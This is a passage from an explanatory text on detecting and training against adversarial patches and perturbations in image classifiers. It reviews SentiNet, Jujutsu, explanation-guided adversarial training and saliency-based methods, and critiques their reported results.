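Like attackers, defenders can use a heatmap to find the region that most affects the classifier's answer. They can then test that region by pasting it into other photographs. If it is a patch designed to work in any photograph, it should change the classifier's answer in those too. Defenders can also use explanations during training to penalise a network for relying on anything outside the object.

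### SentiNet

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector on the first idea. It needs no examples of attacks, only the classifier and some clean images:

1. Classify the incoming image and compute the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class. Keep the area where the map reaches at least 15% of its maximum.
2. Cut the image into segments, classify each one, and take the two most confident answers other than the predicted class. Compute maps for these two classes and remove any overlap from the first area. This helps to separate a patch from an ordinary object beside it.
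3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many of them get the incoming image's label.
4. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the clean images and record the classifier's average confidence.
5. Flag the incoming image if these two numbers, taken together, are unusually high compared with those for clean images.

Step 4 controls for the effect of covering the object. If a region is large enough to hide the object, noise of the same size hides it too, and the classifier's confidence falls. Noise the size of a small patch leaves confidence high.

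Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on an ordinary network and on two that an attacker had tampered with. One responded to a small square (a "trojan trigger"), and the other to a yellow flower stuck on a stop sign (a "backdoor"). The detection rates cover only images on which the attack had worked.

| Attack | Attacks detected | Clean images passed |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan trigger, face recognition | 99.2% | 99.8% |
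| Flower backdoor, road signs | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| "Toaster" patch, ImageNet | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Two "toaster" patches | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| Printed patch beside a banana, video frames | 93.7% | 90.2% |

The patches in the third row covered about a quarter of the image, far more than most of the patches described earlier. If one image in 1,000 contained a patch, a detector with the rates in that row would raise about 48 false alarms for every patch it caught. Checking an image took about 2.5 seconds, which Chou and colleagues considered too slow for driving.

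### Patches that avoid the heatmap

SentiNet fails if the heatmap misses the patch, so Chou and colleagues optimised patches both to cause a misclassification and to shrink the heatmap they produced. The two aims conflicted, and only about 10% of attempts achieved both. They concluded that Grad-CAM captures something a patch can't easily work without.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) got a very different result in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*. On three ImageNet networks, their patches produced the target class in most photographs, while Grad-CAM gave the patch no more weight than its share of the image area. Most of these patches only had to work in one photograph and at one position, which is easier than working in any photograph at any position. But Grad-CAM also failed to highlight patches trained on many photographs, and these usually produced the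 target class in new photographs.

Subramanya and colleagues showed that a detector can't rely on Grad-CAM to find a patch designed to evade it. They didn't run their patches through SentiNet, so they didn't show that SentiNet fails. Occlusion was harder to evade, and in their test an occlusion map still gave the patch nearly four times its share of the importance.

In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021) criticised SentiNet for raising too many false alarms and failing to locate patches reliably. Their detector smooths the heatmap, so that one bright pixel can't mislead it, and pastes the suspicious region onto the least salient part of another image, where it is unlikely to cover the object. If both images get the same label, Jujutsu treats the region as a patch, fills it in with an image generator and classifies the repaired image. They report better results than SentiNet on four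 datasets, but Jujutsu, like SentiNet, depends on a gradient-based heatmap to find the patch.

In a direct test, SentiNet did badly for a different reason. The attack in *SLAP* (2020) uses a projector to shine a pattern onto a stop sign. Because the pattern covers much of the sign, SentiNet missed it in 93–100% of the frames, depending on the network and the lighting. Adversarial training worked better. In the dimmest light, it cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 20% on one network and to 0.1% on another, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. However, the researchers didn't redesign the projections to fool the retrained networks.

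### Natural objects and backgrounds

SentiNet detects image regions that make the classifier predict the same label when pasted into almost any other image. An optimised patch is designed to do this, but a pasted natural object usually doesn't. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Region found by the heatmap | Clean images that take its label, out of 100 | Average confidence with noise instead | Flagged? |
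|---|---|---|---|
| Small optimised patch | 95 | 80% | Yes |
| Baseball pasted beside a whale | 4 | 80% | No |
| Underwater background | 90 | 15% | No |

In the earlier whale example, a ball covering 20% of the image could close a gap of 3 logits, and "great white shark" was only 2 logits behind. In most other photographs, "great white shark" would be much further behind, so the ball would leave the label unchanged or change it to "baseball". A patch with five times the ball's advantage would close a gap of 15 logits, so it would work on far more images.

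The test fails on a background for a different reason. A background fills most of the picture, so pasting it onto a clean image hides whatever was there, and so does pasting noise of the same size. Chou and colleagues found that large patches could escape detection for this reason while still usually causing the error. They say that patches made for a single image and attacks spread over several separate regions are also likely to be problems.

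Some natural objects do cause a network to predict the same label across different scenes, but it is unclear whether a detector should flag them. A large enough picture of a real toaster makes a network classify almost any scene as "toaster", and Chou and colleagues question whether this counts as an attack. Predicting "hummingbird" because of a bird feeder is more clearly a fault. But feeders also appear in many ordinary photographs of hummingbirds, and a detector that flagged them would reject some of those photographs too.

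A defender could check for a misleading background by cutting out the object, placing it on black and seeing whether the label changes. But on ImageNet-9, even the better network lost 12 points of accuracy with objects on black, so the check would raise a false alarm on at least roughly 12% of ordinary photographs.

### Penalising evidence outside the object

Training can reduce a network's reliance on the feeder itself. Suppose someone has outlined the object in each training image, so that $m_i$ is 1 for pixels on the object and 0 elsewhere. If $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, the network can be trained to minimise

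$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_i(1-m_i)\,a_i^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second grows when pixels outside the object affect the classifier's output, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Existing methods differ in the attribution they use and in the source of the object's outline. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) uses regions that people judged important, and reports better accuracy and generalisation in detecting synthetic faces, attempts to fool iris scanners, and abnormal chest X-rays. These gains are on new data and do not show that the models resist adversarial perturbations.

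Penalizing gradients outside the object would probably give little protection against small perturbations, because their effect depends on the sum of the absolute gradients over the whole image. If 60% of that sum lies on the object, a penalty that removed all the rest would still leave the attacker with 60% of the original effect. The network might also become more sensitive to the object because it could no longer use the context.

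Adversarial training also addresses changes to the object's pixels, because it trains the classifier on images that an attack has altered everywhere. Two studies from 2026 combine it with explanations.

### Explanation-guided adversarial training

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds three main terms to the ordinary loss. The first keeps the prediction and the Grad-CAM map stable when PGD alters the image. The second, the guidance loss, pulls the map towards a guide that marks the important regions. The third trains the network on blends of two images from the same class.

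They trained ResNet-50 on eight sets of photographs. Four come from VLCS, which covers five kinds of object, and four from wildlife cameras at different locations. The table shows accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack that could change each colour value by up to about 5 out of 255.

| Photographs | Ordinary training | No adversarial term | No guidance loss | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 4.2% | 11.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
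| SUN09 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 17.2% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| Camera 38 | 9.8% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Camera 43 | 16.4% | 18.9% | 49.6% | 48.3% |
| Camera 46 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| Camera 100 | 12.1% | 26.6% | 62.4% | 55.3% |

On the eighth set, Caltech101, the full method raised accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 98.2%. Without the guidance loss, accuracy still reached 97.3%. The method clearly works against this attack, but the guidance loss adds almost nothing to its robustness and sometimes reduces it. Removing the adversarial term lowers robustness far more than removing the guidance loss does.

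Chen and colleagues argue that the guidance loss is worth keeping because it improves the explanations. In their own deletion test, however, it improved the result on four of the eight sets and worsened it on the other four.

The version without the guidance loss still penalises changes in the heatmap, so it isn't plain adversarial training. The paper's comparison did not include plain PGD training, which would have shown whether explanations contribute to robustness here. The full method also did better than the other methods against FGSM, a version of FGSM with momentum, and SCA, an attack that uses a diffusion model. It still lost much of its accuracy under strong attacks, falling to 10–20% on the wildlife photographs under the strongest PGD ones.

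### Refinement with LIME

*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME to find features that a network should rely on less. LIME hides different parts of an image, records the network's scores, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from the parts left visible, with each part's weight serving as its attribution.

The method marks a feature as spurious if it has a high attribution that a reference network doesn't share, a very large gradient, or an attribution that varies a lot when the image changes slightly. It then masks these features, penalises their gradients, trains on FGSM images and starts again. This is the accuracy of ResNet-18 under attack:

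| Dataset and attack | Limit on the change (scale 0–1) | Ordinary training | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.01 | 54.3% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.03 | 22.0% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.01 | 44.1% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 0.01 | 30.4% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 0.01 | 23.1% | 42.0% |

These gains are substantial, but only the refined network trained on attacked images. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a network that had adversarial training alone, so LIME's contribution could be large or close to zero.

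The results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and weather effects, are harder to interpret. Under the weaker FGSM attack, the refined network averaged 87.2% accuracy on these degraded images, compared with 72.6% on ordinary CIFAR-10. Degraded images should be harder to classify, so the two experiments probably used different training or test conditions. On foggy images, accuracy stayed at 57–58% as FGSM grew stronger but fell to 2% under PGD, so testing with a one-step attack like FGSM can greatly overstate robustness.

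Another weakness is that comparison with a reference network won't mark the feeder as spurious if that network also uses it as evidence for "hummingbird", as several ImageNet classifiers do.

### Saliency-guided training alone

Saliency-guided training randomizes the pixels with the smallest gradients and trains the network to give the same answer as before. It needs no outlines and makes gradient maps cleaner. Karkehabadi (2023), in *Does Saliency-Based Training Bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?*, tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with FGSM, PGD and a similar step-by-step attack. The networks trained this way did worse under attack than ordinary ones. Karkehabadi suggests that concentrating the gradient on the object helps an attacker, because the attacker also follows the gradient.

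*Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique, 2024) found the opposite on the same two datasets. On MNIST, under a PGD attack with a limit of 0.2, accuracy was 16.4% with ordinary training, 49.1% with saliency-guided training and 55.7% with saliency-guided and adversarial training combined. But the baseline of adversarial training with FGSM reached only 8.3%, which is worse than ordinary training, so it is a poor guide to how well good adversarial training would do. The two studies used different networks for MNIST, and neither included an attack that works without gradients, which would help show whether the network had become more robust or had only made its gradients less useful to the attacker.

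*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020) is an older study with better controls. Instead of attacking images during training, it changed each one in a direction taken from a saliency map, which needs less computation. It compared this with adding random noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a five-step PGD attack. The saliency rows use maps from an adversarially trained ResNet-10.

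| Training | Limit 1 out of 255 | Limit 4 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 0.3% |
| Random noise | 61.2% | 2.6% |
| Saliency maps | 63.3% | 3.7% |
| PGD adversarial training | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| PGD adversarial training and saliency maps | 80.7% | 62.5% |

Saliency maps alone were barely better than noise, and both were nearly useless against the stronger attack. With maps from an ordinary ResNet-10, accuracy under the weaker attack was only 10.9%, far below that of the undefended network. Mangla and colleagues also used object boxes as maps on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Marking the object's location hardly helped, as accuracy under the weaker attack was 9.8% with the boxes and 9.5% with noise.

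### What these defences cost

Someone has to outline the objects, or the method needs a substitute. Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as their guide, which costs nothing but treats bright areas as important. In a photograph of a dark bird against a bright sky, that would be the sky. In a test of their method, a network trained on Caltech101 classified 46.6% of the VOC2007 photographs correctly with greyscale guides and 56.8% with guides that people had drawn. (The table's caption names VOC2007 as the training set, but the figures match those for Caltech101 elsewhere in the paper.)

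Ignoring context also reduces accuracy when the object is hard to see. Suppose a clear hummingbird adds 5 to the "hummingbird" logit, a feeder adds 8, and the best rival class has a logit of 3. A blurred bird that adds only 2 is classified correctly at a feeder, where the logit is 10. If training has removed the feeder's effect, the logit is only 2 and the classifier picks the rival class. Training on randomised backgrounds similarly reduced accuracy on ImageNet-9.

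Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) try to recover some of that accuracy by training without altering the regions that annotators marked as important. The network can then learn patterns on the object that are useful but fragile. They report higher accuracy on ordinary images and high robustness, although an attacker can still alter those patterns.

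A network can also satisfy the penalty without giving up the feature. Let $u$ be the strength of the feeder in an image, from 0 to 1, and suppose it adds

$$\frac{8}{1+e^{-20(u-0.5)}}$$

to the "hummingbird" logit. A full-strength feeder adds almost exactly 8, but the gradient there is only 0.007 because the curve has levelled off. A penalty on gradients would hardly register the feeder, yet removing it would change the logit by 8. Penalising a Grad-CAM map has a different gap, because the cells on the object can contain information about the background. Bareeva and colleagues' faked visualisations show that training can change an explanation a great deal while barely affecting a network's answers.

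Subramanya and colleagues tested ordinary adversarial patches on GAIN, a network trained with object outlines to produce better Grad-CAM maps. The patches still made it predict the target class in 94% of tests. The study had no matching network without this training, so the training may have made GAIN somewhat harder to fool.

### The attacks used to test each defence

| Defence | Attacks in the tests |
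|---|---|
| SentiNet | Optimised patches, trojan triggers, a backdoor, projected light |
| Jujutsu | Optimised patches, including physical ones |
| GAIN | Optimised patches, small perturbations excluded |
| Explanation-guided adversarial training | Small perturbations, changes made with a diffusion model |
| Refinement with LIME | Small perturbations, including on degraded images |
| Saliency-guided training | Small perturbations |
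| Mangla and colleagues' saliency-based training | Small perturbations, random noise |
| Redgrave and Czajka's adversarial training | Small perturbations |

None of these tests used a natural object chosen to exploit an association, or a background chosen to trigger another class. The flower on the stop sign comes closest, but the attacker had trained the network to respond to it. Better evidence on those attacks comes from training on randomised backgrounds and from SpuFix, which subtracts known spurious features from the logit. Penalising a classifier for using evidence outside the object should in principle help most when the attacker changes only the object's surroundings, but most of the training methods here were tested against attacks that could alter every pixel.
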